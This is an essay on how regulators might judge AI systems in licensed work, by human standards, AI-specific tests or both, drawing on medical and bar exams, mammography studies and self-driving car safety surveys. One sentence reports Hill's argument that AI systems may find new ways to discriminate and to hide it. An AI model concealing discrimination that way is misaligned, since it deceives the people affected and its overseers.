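# Judging AI systems by human standards, by AI-specific tests, or by both

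## Standards, tests and the three positions

In most countries, people must show that they are fit to drive, treat patients or advise clients on the law before they may do so. AI systems now do parts of this work, and regulators have to decide what to require of them. They can hold AI systems to the standards that already bind people in the occupation, or design new tests around the ways AI systems fail, many of which are rare in people. They can also require both. The dispute over these options draws on law, safety engineering and psychometrics, the science of measuring people's abilities and traits with tests.

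Spain uses national multiple-choice exams to admit doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists to specialty training. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) gave the January 2026 exams to four large language models (AI systems that produce text, like the one behind ChatGPT). They tested twelve set-ups, varying the instructions and, for one model, the amount of reasoning. The best set-up answered 94.8% of the 839 questions correctly.

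Results like this are now common. *Performance of large language models* reports that three of four recent models beat the indicative pass mark of 74% on the written part of the British fellowship exam in urology, and that an older version of ChatGPT had scored 35%. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* pooled 120 evaluations from 2021 to June 2025 and found that 13 of 16 models scored above a 60% pass threshold.

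A regulator can conclude from the Spanish result that these models, given a question of this form and a short list of answers, usually pick the right one. Clumsy question-writing doesn't explain this, since someone who always chose the longest answer would have scored 34.6%. But an examiner who knows which questions human candidates get wrong has a poor guide to which ones the models will get wrong. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón ranked the questions by how many human candidates got them right, then by how many of the set-ups did, and the two rankings correlated at 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In a simulation that treated the models simply as stronger candidates on the human scale, the correlation was 0.63. The models did worse on questions with images, where the odds of a right answer were about a third of the odds elsewhere, even when the models received the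 image.

*Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* points out that evaluations based on medical exam questions treat each question in isolation, while a doctor moves through a case from symptoms to tests to treatment and follow-up, and each decision depends on the one before. If a system is right 94.8% of the time at each of five steps, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole case right about 77% of the time. A written paper also leaves out some of what human candidates face. When claims spread in 2023 that ChatGPT could pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the programme that runs the exam replied that the studies had left out questions with pictures and heart sounds, as well as the computer simulations of clinical work (USMLE, 2023).

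### Standard, test and regime

A standard is a required level of performance, and a test is a way of finding out whether someone or something has reached it. The psychometrician Michael Kane illustrated the difference with lifeguards in The Bar Examiner (2002), a journal for the people who run American lawyers' exams. Almost everyone agrees on the standard that a lifeguard must be able to swim out and bring back an unconscious person. They may still disagree about how far and how fast the candidate should swim in the test, and how heavy the body should be.

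On a written exam, the standard is expressed as a pass mark, usually set by the Angoff method. A panel of practitioners imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the estimates. For example, if the estimates for four questions are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the pass mark is 2. The pass mark is therefore a forecast of how a barely competent person would score. A machine can also score 2, but the panel made no forecast about machines.

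Data alone cannot determine where to set a pass mark. Kane and Kane (2018) argue in *Standard Setting 101* that authorities set pass marks rather than discover them. Too low a mark exposes the public to incompetent practitioners, while too high a mark excludes people who would have done the job well and makes their services scarcer and more expensive. The mark is therefore a policy choice, which matters when someone proposes applying a human pass mark to a machine as if it were an objective fact.

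A test comes with rules about who must pass what and when, and about what happens after a failure. American doctors take their licensing exam in parts, usually the first two during medical school and the last during hospital training. Many state boards limit the number of attempts, and often allow further ones only after more training. For AI systems, somebody has to decide from scratch whether to test the underlying model or the product a company has built on it, whether an update requires a new test, and who must withdraw or repair a system that fails.

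The standard and the test can vary independently. An article from the World Economic Forum (2018) proposed putting human test drivers and driving software through the same scenarios, over many trials, and certifying any car that did at least as well as the people. The standard is human, but the test, as the article noted, is closer to a drug trial than to a driving test. A regulator could go further and run the software through thousands of simulated near-collisions that no learner driver will face, and still require only that it do as well as a competent driver. A standard defined by what a stated kind of person achieves or owes is a human-equivalent standard.

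An authority could also do the opposite and keep a human test but set a different standard for machines. On the American medical licensing exam, 60% correct roughly indicates a pass, according to *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, and *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination* puts the average human score on the exam's second part at around 82%. The authority could keep the same questions and require a machine to score 95%. It could also fail the machine for a single answer that would have killed the patient, while passing a human candidate who made the same mistake.

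| | Test designed for people | Test designed for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Level taken from people** | A model sits the urology paper and must reach the surgeons' 74% | Driving software meets thousands of simulated hazards and must avoid as many collisions as a competent driver would |
| **Level set in some other way** | A model sits the same paper and must reach 95%, with no fatal error | A model receives each question in twenty trivially different wordings and must give the same answer every time |

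The level of performance a system should reach depends partly on its job. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), which discusses the accuracy requirement in the European Union's AI Act, gives the example of a system that looks for skin disease. The system should have to outperform dermatologists if it replaces check-ups with them, but a lower level may be enough if it only complements visits to a general practitioner. The same photographs could be used to test it in both cases.

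### What a human licence takes for granted

A licensing exam samples a small part of what a practitioner needs, so licensing authorities also require other evidence. FSMB's *About Physician Licensure*, from the federation of American state medical boards, lists what a doctor must show besides the exam: a medical degree, at least one year of hospital training after it, and mental, moral and physical fitness to practise. Many boards also check criminal records. Doctors must renew their licence, usually every one or two years, and nearly everywhere they must keep studying to do so. SRA's *Qualifying as a solicitor*, from the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales, lists similar requirements: a degree or its equivalent, two exams, two years of work experience, and a check of character and suitability.

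Even a driving licence depends on more than the road test, according to Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars. *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric* (Koopman, 2020) argues that the birth certificate is part of the test, because it shows the driver's age. No American state that he knows of lets a twelve-year-old drive on public roads, however well the child drives. Being 16 stands in for things the examiner never checks, such as growing more careful when a situation turns strange and understanding what an accident would mean. The road test covers parking and turn signals but not a burst tyre or failed brakes, and the examiner trusts the new driver to work out what to do in those cases.

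These inferences let an authority grant broad permission on little evidence. For example, an American medical licence covers "the general, undifferentiated practice of medicine" and is not divided by specialty. Most of the support for these inferences is missing or different for an AI system.

Before doctors get a full licence, they go through schooling and supervised practice. Teachers and senior colleagues watch them deal with patients for a long time, and can stop a career that is going wrong. A language model learns from enormous amounts of text, and no stage of its training resembles a year of supervised work on a ward, although some proposals for licensing clinical AI would add such a stage.

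Human candidates also have a body and mind in common. The computer scientist Ernest Davis makes this the central point of his OECD chapter, *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*. He observes that exam designers assume the basic features of human intelligence and so never test for them. Hardly any exam checks common sense. None, he says, rewards a candidate for answering "I don't know", though in practice it can matter a great deal that practitioners recognise the limits of their own knowledge. Many of his examples of what AI cannot do date from about 2020 and are now outdated, but his observation about exams does not depend on them. When a machine passes an exam, somebody still has to check separately whether it has the abilities the examiners took for granted.

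Discipline also works differently for AI systems. A doctor who harms patients through carelessness can lose their licence, livelihood and reputation, and that prospect keeps people careful when nobody is looking. A model has no career to lose, so any penalty falls on a company, and it may be hard to say which one. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which the developer knows the model's weaknesses, a second firm adapts it, and a third uses it and best understands that use, but none of them sees the whole chain.

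Last, the person who passes an exam is the same person who then does the job, but a developer can change a model after testing it and can run many copies of it at once.

### Competence, conduct and validity

Professions hold their members to standards of competence and conduct. Competence standards concern how well someone does a task, such as whether a doctor finds the tumour or a lawyer cites the right case. Conduct standards concern how someone behaves while doing it, such as whether they take care, tell the truth and stay within the authority that the client or the law has given them. Kane notes in The Bar Examiner that, oddly, professions write their ethical rules down in codes, often in detail, but mostly leave the standard for competent work as an unwritten understanding among members. Professions use exams mainly to test competence, and rely on character checks and the threat of discipline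 for most of conduct. A machine's passing the written exam is therefore evidence of its competence but very little evidence about its conduct.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a test score. It belongs to the conclusion, so the same exam can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón write that their findings give no reason to distrust the Spanish exams as a way of choosing among human graduates, and that the models' scores do not establish how the models would perform in a clinic. For licences, the pass mark matters as much as the questions. NCME's *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025) quotes the American testing profession's rules, under which the validity of a licensing decision depends on whether the pass mark separates adequate from inadequate performance. A mark that does this among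 people may not do it among machines, or when machines are compared with people.

### Three positions

Some hold that human standards are enough for AI systems, because the law has already worked out how well a driver or an adviser must perform. Reed and colleagues, lawyers at Queen Mary University of London whose project Microsoft funds, think the most workable standard is that an AI system does at least as well as a human would in the same situation. The World Economic Forum article took the same position on cars. Neither ties the standard to a human exam, and Reed and colleagues also want new duties for the firms along the supply chain. Others make the cruder argument that a road test good enough for a sixteen-year-old is good enough for a car. Koopman had met that argument often enough by 2016 to write a rebuttal.

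Others would replace human tests with AI-specific tests, which look for failures that are typical of AI systems but rare or absent in people. The clearest statement of this view is *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a position paper by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), who are researchers in machine learning and measurement. Davis holds a similar view. He denies that an AI program is "an unusual human being" and would not judge it by the criteria employers apply to job applicants. Both works are about measurement, and neither specifies how well a system must perform before it may do a professional's job.

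The third position, which may be called a parallel regime, is that an AI system should both meet a human-equivalent standard and pass AI-specific tests. A regulator could hold this position by agreeing with Reed and colleagues about the level of the standard and with Sühr and colleagues about the tests. Koopman holds a version of it for self-driving cars. He wants a road test, because a car that cannot pass one plainly has a problem, and he also wants evidence that its makers engineered it with the rigour usual for life-critical software. He would ask for that evidence before the car takes any driving test, just as a learner must first be 16.

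## Which human, and equal in what respect

Someone who asks that an AI system be "as good as a human" hasn't said which human they mean or what should be equal. A new graduate and a senior consultant perform very differently, and the comparison could be of results, behaviour, reasoning or kinds of mistakes. The same system can pass or fail depending on which human and which of these a regulator chooses. The person or group that the regulator picks for the comparison is the reference human.

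### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A well-known dispute about which humans to compare AI with concerns the American bar exam, which law graduates normally have to pass before they can practise. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the percentile and found that OpenAI's technical report cited none. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, but Illinois used to publish charts for its own, similar exam. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 falls at the 90th percentile. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-timers. On a July chart, GPT-4's score falls at about the 68th percentile.

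People also retake the exam in July, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-timers alone. The estimate mainly assumes that scores follow a bell curve whose spread can be worked out from New York's pass rate. GPT-4 outscored 62 of every 100 first-timers. About 31 of those 62 had scored below 270, the most common pass mark, and so had failed. The other 31 were among the 69 who passed, which puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile of people who qualified as lawyers (the paper's abstract gives about the 48th). It did worse on the essays, which make up half of the exam.

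| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | about 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 15th |

Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito, two of the researchers who had run the simulated exam, stood by the 90th-percentile figure. In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) they called it conservative, because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared the model with people who sat the exam before the pandemic disrupted law students' learning. Neither reason accounts for the repeat takers. Martínez got almost the same multiple-choice result on a rerun (75.6% correct, against 75.7%) but doubted the essay score, because the graders had departed from the official procedure.

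A licensing authority could ignore all this, since 298 is above 270. The percentile matters to a client deciding whether to consult GPT-4 instead of a lawyer, for whom the last row of the table is the relevant one. Percentiles also shift when the test-takers change. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026) reports that the national average on the multiple-choice part dropped from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026. A model with the same score in both years would have ranked higher in 2026.

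### Candidates for the reference human

The broadest choice is the average person. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would report a system's percentile in this sample for each of ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost everyone. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, would compare AI systems with everyone in the world. On their scale, the difficulty of a question is −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and B is a base that they estimate from data. If B is 10, a question that one person in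 a hundred can answer has difficulty 2. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they have a language model estimate p from smaller groups' results.

Both proposals are meant for tracking AI in general, and they would make poor licensing rules. Most adults can't read a mammogram, so a machine could read one better than the average adult and still be dangerous.

Licensing exams take as their standard the barely competent candidate of the Angoff method. Schwartz (2025) describes how 84 lawyers, judges, teachers and admissions officials defined this candidate for the new American bar exam. The candidate knows the core legal concepts, spots the significant issues and writes at a functional level, but may still need guidance with complex analysis and professional judgment. This fits the exam's purpose, which NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) describes as measuring the knowledge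 and skills needed for "safe and effective entry-level practice". An AI system that matches this candidate performs as well as someone who would normally have a senior colleague to ask.

The competent practitioner is a more demanding standard. Competence here means what practitioners owe their clients and the public, which can differ from what they usually do. A competent driver keeps to the speed limit even if most drivers don't. Britain's law on self-driving cars uses this standard with its "careful and competent" driver. A regulator could go further and imagine an ideal practitioner who never gets tired or distracted, but no such person exists to measure.

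Researchers can measure experts' performance, but the result depends on how they combine the scores. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills that matter for biosecurity, uses the mean score of biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in designing AI experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and keeps the best attempt. This sets a higher standard than any one of those experts would. If two experts each do well on half the tasks, independently of each other, the better attempt will be good on three quarters of them.

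Studies also differ in the tools they allow people to use. The 424 people who provided the human scores for *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) could search the internet and consult AI, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. *ABC-Bench* banned AI help and used screenshots to check. *TasteVal* gave its experts an AI model to write their code but didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. For a licensing decision, it makes sense to allow the tools practitioners have at work.

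The human standard may be the work of more than one person. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so a machine that equals one radiologist doesn't equal the existing service.

### Equal in what respect

Suppose a radiologist and a machine each read scans from 100 women with breast cancer, and each misses 10 of the cancers. Both have a sensitivity (the share of cancers found) of 90%. All 10 of the radiologist's misses are faint tumours, while the machine misses 6 faint tumours and 4 obvious ones. Suppose also that the obvious tumours are larger and more advanced, so missing one does five times as much harm as missing a faint one. If missing a faint tumour counts as one unit of harm, the radiologist's misses do 10 units and the machine's do 6 + 4 × 5 = 26. The four women whose obvious tumours the machine missed also have a grievance that the others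 lack, because almost any radiologist would have found their cancer.

In real mammograms the difference can be reversed. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, collected 26 cancers on which a commercial AI system and human readers disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the human readers missed. Fourteen radiologists who reviewed the images rated the human misses "very visible" more often than the AI misses (26% of ratings, compared with 17%). The sample is tiny, and the researchers picked it for disagreement, so it can't show how often either kind of miss happens. But *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance*, which studied cancers found between screenings, reported that AI flagged 90% of the exams in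 which a reader had overlooked a visible cancer.

AI systems miss some cancers that people can see. *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Korean study in which AI missed 14% of 1,097 invasive cancers. Radiologists judged 62% of the missed cancers actionable, although radiologists had also missed about a third of them. In one study covered by *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, six of the seven cancers that AI missed looked like spiculated masses, lumps with spikes radiating from them, a classic sign of cancer. A regulator who wants to know about harm therefore has to ask for a list of the cancers each system missed, sorted by size and visibility.

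A machine can perform better than people overall and still make different errors. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 AI models and 153 people on questions about images. Each model correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most people got wrong, even when those people had read the question first and had unlimited time to look at the image. For the stronger models, most of these questions came from sets that include small details in large images, which people may have been unable to make out on a fixed-size screen. Individual models got up to 353 of the 960 questions wrong, and their errors were spread across many kinds of question.

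Two drivers can also have the same outcome but behave differently. If one runs a red light at an empty junction and the other stops, neither crashes, but the first has broken the law. Behaviour is easier to check than outcomes when serious accidents are rare, because an examiner can see a car run a light but may wait years for a crash.

Some professions also care about how a person reached the answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had 42 Thai law students and eight language models answer the same three bar-style questions. The examiners didn't know that any of the answers came from machines. Under the Thai rules, a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning earns at most 1 mark out of 10, while a wrong conclusion with good reasoning earns 2 to 4. The models averaged 13.12 marks out of 30,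 which is below the usual pass mark of 15 but within the range of the students' scores, so both critics and enthusiasts of AI can cite the result.

The examiners disagreed about how to mark reasoning. The marking rules didn't specify a mark for answers that reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8, and the third gave them 1 or 2. A regulator that requires reasoning as good as a lawyer's has to decide which of these examiners is right.

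Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by judging what a system accomplishes and ignoring how it does so. This avoids failing a machine for reaching good answers in an unfamiliar way. The argument for examining the reasoning is that it helps predict how the system will do on the next case. A lawyer who got the right answer by misreading the statute may well get the next case wrong.

### How good the human baselines are

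Once a regulator has chosen a reference human, it needs to know how well that person does. A human baseline is the measured score of actual people on the test given to the AI system. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 of these baselines in a position paper. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, list the main faults: small samples of people who were easy to recruit, different sets of questions for people and models, and unreported uncertainty in the scores. The position paper recommends more rigorous baselines and offers a checklist for designing, running and reporting them.

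Work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of how well AI answers questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one paper stated a time limit.

They then measured how much such details matter. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards got 66.9% right. When people read the question first and had unlimited time, they got 81.0%. Thirteen of the 20 models beat the first score, but only six beat the second. So whether the other seven counted as "superhuman" depended on a detail that almost none of the 101 papers reported.

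How participants are recruited matters about as much. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people to work out whether "they" in a text meant one person or several. Paid online workers scored 68.5% if they described themselves as experts in English and 69.0% if they didn't, while students recruited locally scored 80.8%. A model scoring 75% would do better than both groups of online workers but worse than the students.

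Better baselines exist, but they cost money. *ABC-Bench* checked its biologists' résumés, paid them $200 per task and allowed up to five hours for each. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. It asks developers with no human baseline to explain why. A regulator could ask for the same information before accepting any claim that a system equals a professional.

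### What the choice commits a regulator to

A regulator who picks the average practitioner as the standard accepts practitioners' current rate of harm, and has to measure their performance and keep measuring it as it changes. If a machine with average results replaces practitioners at random, the public is no worse off overall, but patients who would have seen a better-than-average doctor get worse care.

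If the standard is the barely qualified entrant, the regulator has to arrange supervision for the machine, because that standard assumes the entrant is supervised. If the standard is instead the competent practitioner, someone has to judge what such a person would have done in each disputed case, which statistics can't settle.

An expert standard can also harm patients, even though it seems cautious. Van Winkel and colleagues note that some countries are short of skilled radiologists. Where patients would otherwise wait a long time for a reading or get none at all, refusing a machine that is slightly worse than an expert may lead to more deaths.

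If the standard is a person with tools, it rises whenever the tools improve. Once practitioners use the AI system under review, the system alone would also have to do as well as a practitioner using it, which is possible only if the practitioner adds nothing.

For some tasks no human sets a useful standard, because even experts are bad at them. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 practitioners to predict the results of 50 A/B tests, experiments in which a company shows different users different versions of something, such as a web page. Each practitioner had at least two years' experience with such tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests, so an AI could match them by guessing at random.

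Whether AI has surpassed every human depends on the task. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scorers on all four of the objective Indian law exams tested, in one case by an average of 25 points. But on written papers from the exam for lawyers who file cases in India's Supreme Court, all five graders gave the human answers a higher total than Gemini's.

Once AI systems outperform the best human, comparing them with humans no longer separates good systems from bad ones. Suppose the best radiologist misses 5 cancers in 100, one AI system misses 3 and another misses 1. Both systems beat every human, but a hospital that buys the worse one will miss two more cancers in every 100 than if it had bought the other. To rule out the worse system, the regulator would have to set a maximum rate of missed cancers or compare each new system with the best one already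 available, as drug regulators sometimes compare a new drug with an existing treatment. Radiologists could still review the three missed cancers and judge whether any of them was obvious.

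## The argument for one standard for people and machines

One argument for holding AI systems to human standards starts from the patients, passengers and clients who bear the risk:

1. People exposed to a risk care about how large it is, and not about whether a person or a machine creates it.
2. Equal risks deserve equal rules.
3. The standards for human practitioners already express a level of risk that society accepts.
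4. Therefore an AI system should have to meet that level, no lower and no higher.

### Two surgeons behind a curtain

Suppose two surgeons work behind a curtain, one a person and the other a robot that operates without human help. Each has performed the same operation on 10,000 similar patients and lost 200 of them, and their patients' pain, complications and recovery times also match. A patient who wants only to survive and recover has no reason to pay to find out which surgeon is which, because her risk of dying is 2% with either.

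Suppose a regulator requires the robot, but not the human surgeon, to get its death rate down to 1%. Until it does, its patients either go to the surgeon, and 2% of those patients still die, or wait because the surgeon is fully booked. The stricter rule might push the makers to improve the robot sooner, but it saves no lives until then. If the regulator instead allowed the robot a death rate of 3%, its patients would face a greater risk for no medical benefit.

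Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked readers of a British eye charity's newsletter to rank different ways of reading eye scans. Most of the 181 people who completed the survey had macular disease. The error rate accounted for 34.4% of the weight in their rankings, whether anyone checked the first reading for 33.6%, speed for 21.1%, and whether the first reader was a human or an AI for only 10.9%. On average, respondents had almost no preference between a human and an AI, so those who did have a preference seem to have been divided. The respondents chose to take part, and another 193 people gave up before the end, so the result may not hold for patients in general.

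### Who answers for the harm

When an operation goes wrong, the patient's family may want someone to explain what happened, apologise and perhaps lose their licence. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, a review of medical AI, argues for this reason that accuracy doesn't make a system equivalent to a doctor, who is responsible for each patient. The review adds that a system with 90% accuracy is bound to harm some patients, but a doctor with the same accuracy would too.

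Some patients judge the same mistake differently depending on whether a person or a machine makes it. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI for missing a cancer, because people make mistakes. Most expected technology in healthcare to make none. Two of the women reasoned that a faulty AI would repeat its error across many patients, while a radiologist's bad day affects only a few.

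A regulator can make someone answerable without changing the permitted level of risk, for example by requiring the hospital to compensate the robot's victims, but halving the robot's death rate wouldn't give a bereaved family anyone to hold responsible. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people need the threat of dismissal or disgrace because their motives can lead them astray, and that a machine has no such motives. But the company that sells the machine does have them, since it can save money by testing less.

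A patient might still reasonably accept a slightly higher risk to have a surgeon who is accountable to her, so the claim that people care only about the size of a risk is too strong. The argument needs only the weaker claim that the source of a risk doesn't change how much of it a regulator should allow.

### Whether society accepts the human level

Society may tolerate the harm people cause because it has had no alternative. Kane and Kane point out that a pass mark balances the harm that incompetent practitioners do against the harm of having too few practitioners. A company can copy a machine cheaply, so the same balance could justify a stricter pass mark for machines.

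People also seem to accept the present level partly because they don't know what it is. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a British survey in which 92% of 1,000 respondents underestimated how many people are killed or seriously injured on the country's roads each year. The average guess was less than half the official figure. When people do think about error rates, they want lower ones. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about predictions of credit default, reoffending, healthy behaviour and suitability for a job. Respondents thought that algorithms got about one decision in four wrong, and would accept error rates 14 to 21 percentage points lower than their estimates. Those asked about human experts gave broadly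 similar answers, so respondents wanted fewer errors from people as well as from machines.

A defender of the argument can reply that the human level is still the right comparison, whether or not anyone approves of it, when people will get a human if the regulator refuses the machine. This reply works for the two surgeons but fails once a much safer robot is on sale, just as the best radiologist's record didn't help in choosing between two AI systems that both beat it. Zerilli and colleagues similarly concede that a double standard "would probably be justified" if AI becomes significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

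### The same level on different evidence

The surgeons' death rates were known, but a regulator rarely knows so much about a new machine. Suppose a robot has completed 100 operations without a death. A robot that kills 3% of its patients would do the same about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the regulator can't rule out a death rate above the human rate of 2%.

A human surgeon with 100 successful operations has the same statistical problem, but an authority can also draw on that surgeon's supervised training and on the record of thousands of surgeons who trained the same way. For a new kind of robot, the authority must get the missing evidence from other sources, such as more trials or an inspection of the design. The same limit on risk then applies to both the robot and the human surgeon, but the robot's makers have to do more to show that the robot meets it.

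### The dispute over explanations

Philosophers have argued over a similar question about explanations. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, the bank could explain how the software works internally, or it could give the sort of reasons a loan officer would give. Zerilli and colleagues think reasons like a loan officer's are enough. Those reasons don't reveal what happened in the officer's brain, and people often invent reasons after the fact without realising it. Zerilli and colleagues also cite research finding that even judges are affected by prejudicial press coverage, much as jurors are. Since we accept people's reasons despite these limits, they think it would be a double standard to demand an account of a machine's inner workings.

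They would accept explanations such as telling a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if she had done 10% or less of her driving at night. They criticise a House of Lords committee that in 2018 wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in law, medicine and finance, even if that made the AI somewhat less accurate. Such a rule could keep the better tool out of the places where it would do the most good. They think the standard should depend on the stakes. For decisions such as parole, they want regular independent reviews, whether a person or a machine decides.

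Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, use the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people, to defend a double standard. A faulty sensor sent the Boeing 737 Max's stability system a wrong reading of the plane's angle, and the system pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers need to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. An explanation in terms of reasons, such as that the system "believed" the plane was climbing, leaves this out. Engineers can usually inspect and change a machine's design, which they can't do with a pilot's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we are more responsible for how machines decide than for how other people do, and should by default demand more of machines.

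They also doubt that every system has reasons to give. An image classifier may decide whether a photograph contains a dog partly from a quantity such as x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, where each x is the colour value of a pixel. This quantity doesn't correspond to any ordinary belief about dogs. A second program can produce a readable approximation of the calculation, but nobody can check whether it matches what the classifier did.

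The two sides partly have different audiences in mind. A person refused a loan mostly needs to know what to change or whether to appeal, and the reasons Zerilli and colleagues describe are often enough for that, provided they are accurate. Crash investigators, however, need to know how the system was designed.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill accepts that people are as opaque as machines but denies that demanding more transparency from AI is a double standard. Hill argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable and similar from person to person, so we roughly know what they can lead to. AI systems, by contrast, learn from different data, change quickly, and may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Hill would demand the same transparency from people if their hidden processes were as varied and unpredictable. On this view,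 the same rule applies to both, but it requires more transparency from whatever is less predictable. That fits the equal-risk argument well, although an AI system with a long and steady record would then deserve some relief from the stricter demand.

### How safe people want machines to be

Researchers have asked people how safe a self-driving car must be, and most want it to be much safer than the average driver. A study reported in Claims Journal (2018) concluded that the public would accept self-driving cars only if they were about four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

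*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies in the United States. In the first, 1,745 people said how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would get in, half of them answering about a self-driving car and half about a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the accidents an average driver has. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way they did, and those who rated their own driving more highly demanded safer cars. A second study of 896 people, using percentile ranks, gave similar results.

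The third study tested whether people would demand less safety if they took a more modest view of their own driving. The researchers told half of 1,925 online workers that most people wrongly think they are better than average. This lowered their ratings of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also made them less demanding of human drivers, but had no detectable effect on what they demanded of self-driving cars. Overall, respondents wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. The 11-point gap is evidence that some people care about the source of a risk. But respondents wanted even human drivers to be well above average.

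More recent surveys also show that people expect a lot of self-driving cars. In the December 2024 survey that Suraci describes, 36.8% of respondents said they would use a car exactly as safe as the careful and competent driver of British law. The share was 3.7% for a slightly less safe car, 56.5% for a slightly safer one and about three quarters for a much safer one. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that American drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over those years.

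Some medical staff also demand high performance from AI. In an informal poll at a Danish hospital, reported in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 44 members of a radiology department accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from people reading knee X-rays for arthritis but only 6.8% from AI. They answered the two questions one after the other, which may have encouraged them to give different numbers. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said AI must match the best-performing dermatologist.

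These answers all concern hypothetical machines, and Shariff and colleagues warn that people may behave differently once they can actually ride in one. The answers also don't measure what a regulator should permit. A person who insists on the 79th percentile can refuse to get in, but a ban also stops people who would accept less. Pedestrians, who share the risk without being asked, compare the machine with other people's driving, not their own. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites earlier research in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

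### The cost of waiting

In a 2017 report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, compared allowing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. As Shariff and colleagues summarise it, they estimated that allowing the cars earlier would save hundreds of thousands of additional lives over 30 years. The cars would start saving lives sooner, and data from their use would help engineers improve them.

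About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018. If cars that caused 10% fewer deaths had replaced every driver, they would have saved about 3,700 people that year, while cars that caused 90% fewer would have saved about 33,300. Nine years of the slightly safer car save as many lives as one year of the much safer one. Waiting makes sense only if it brings the much safer car into general use sooner than an early launch would. That could happen if early crashes frightened people away from self-driving cars, which Shariff and colleagues consider a real danger.

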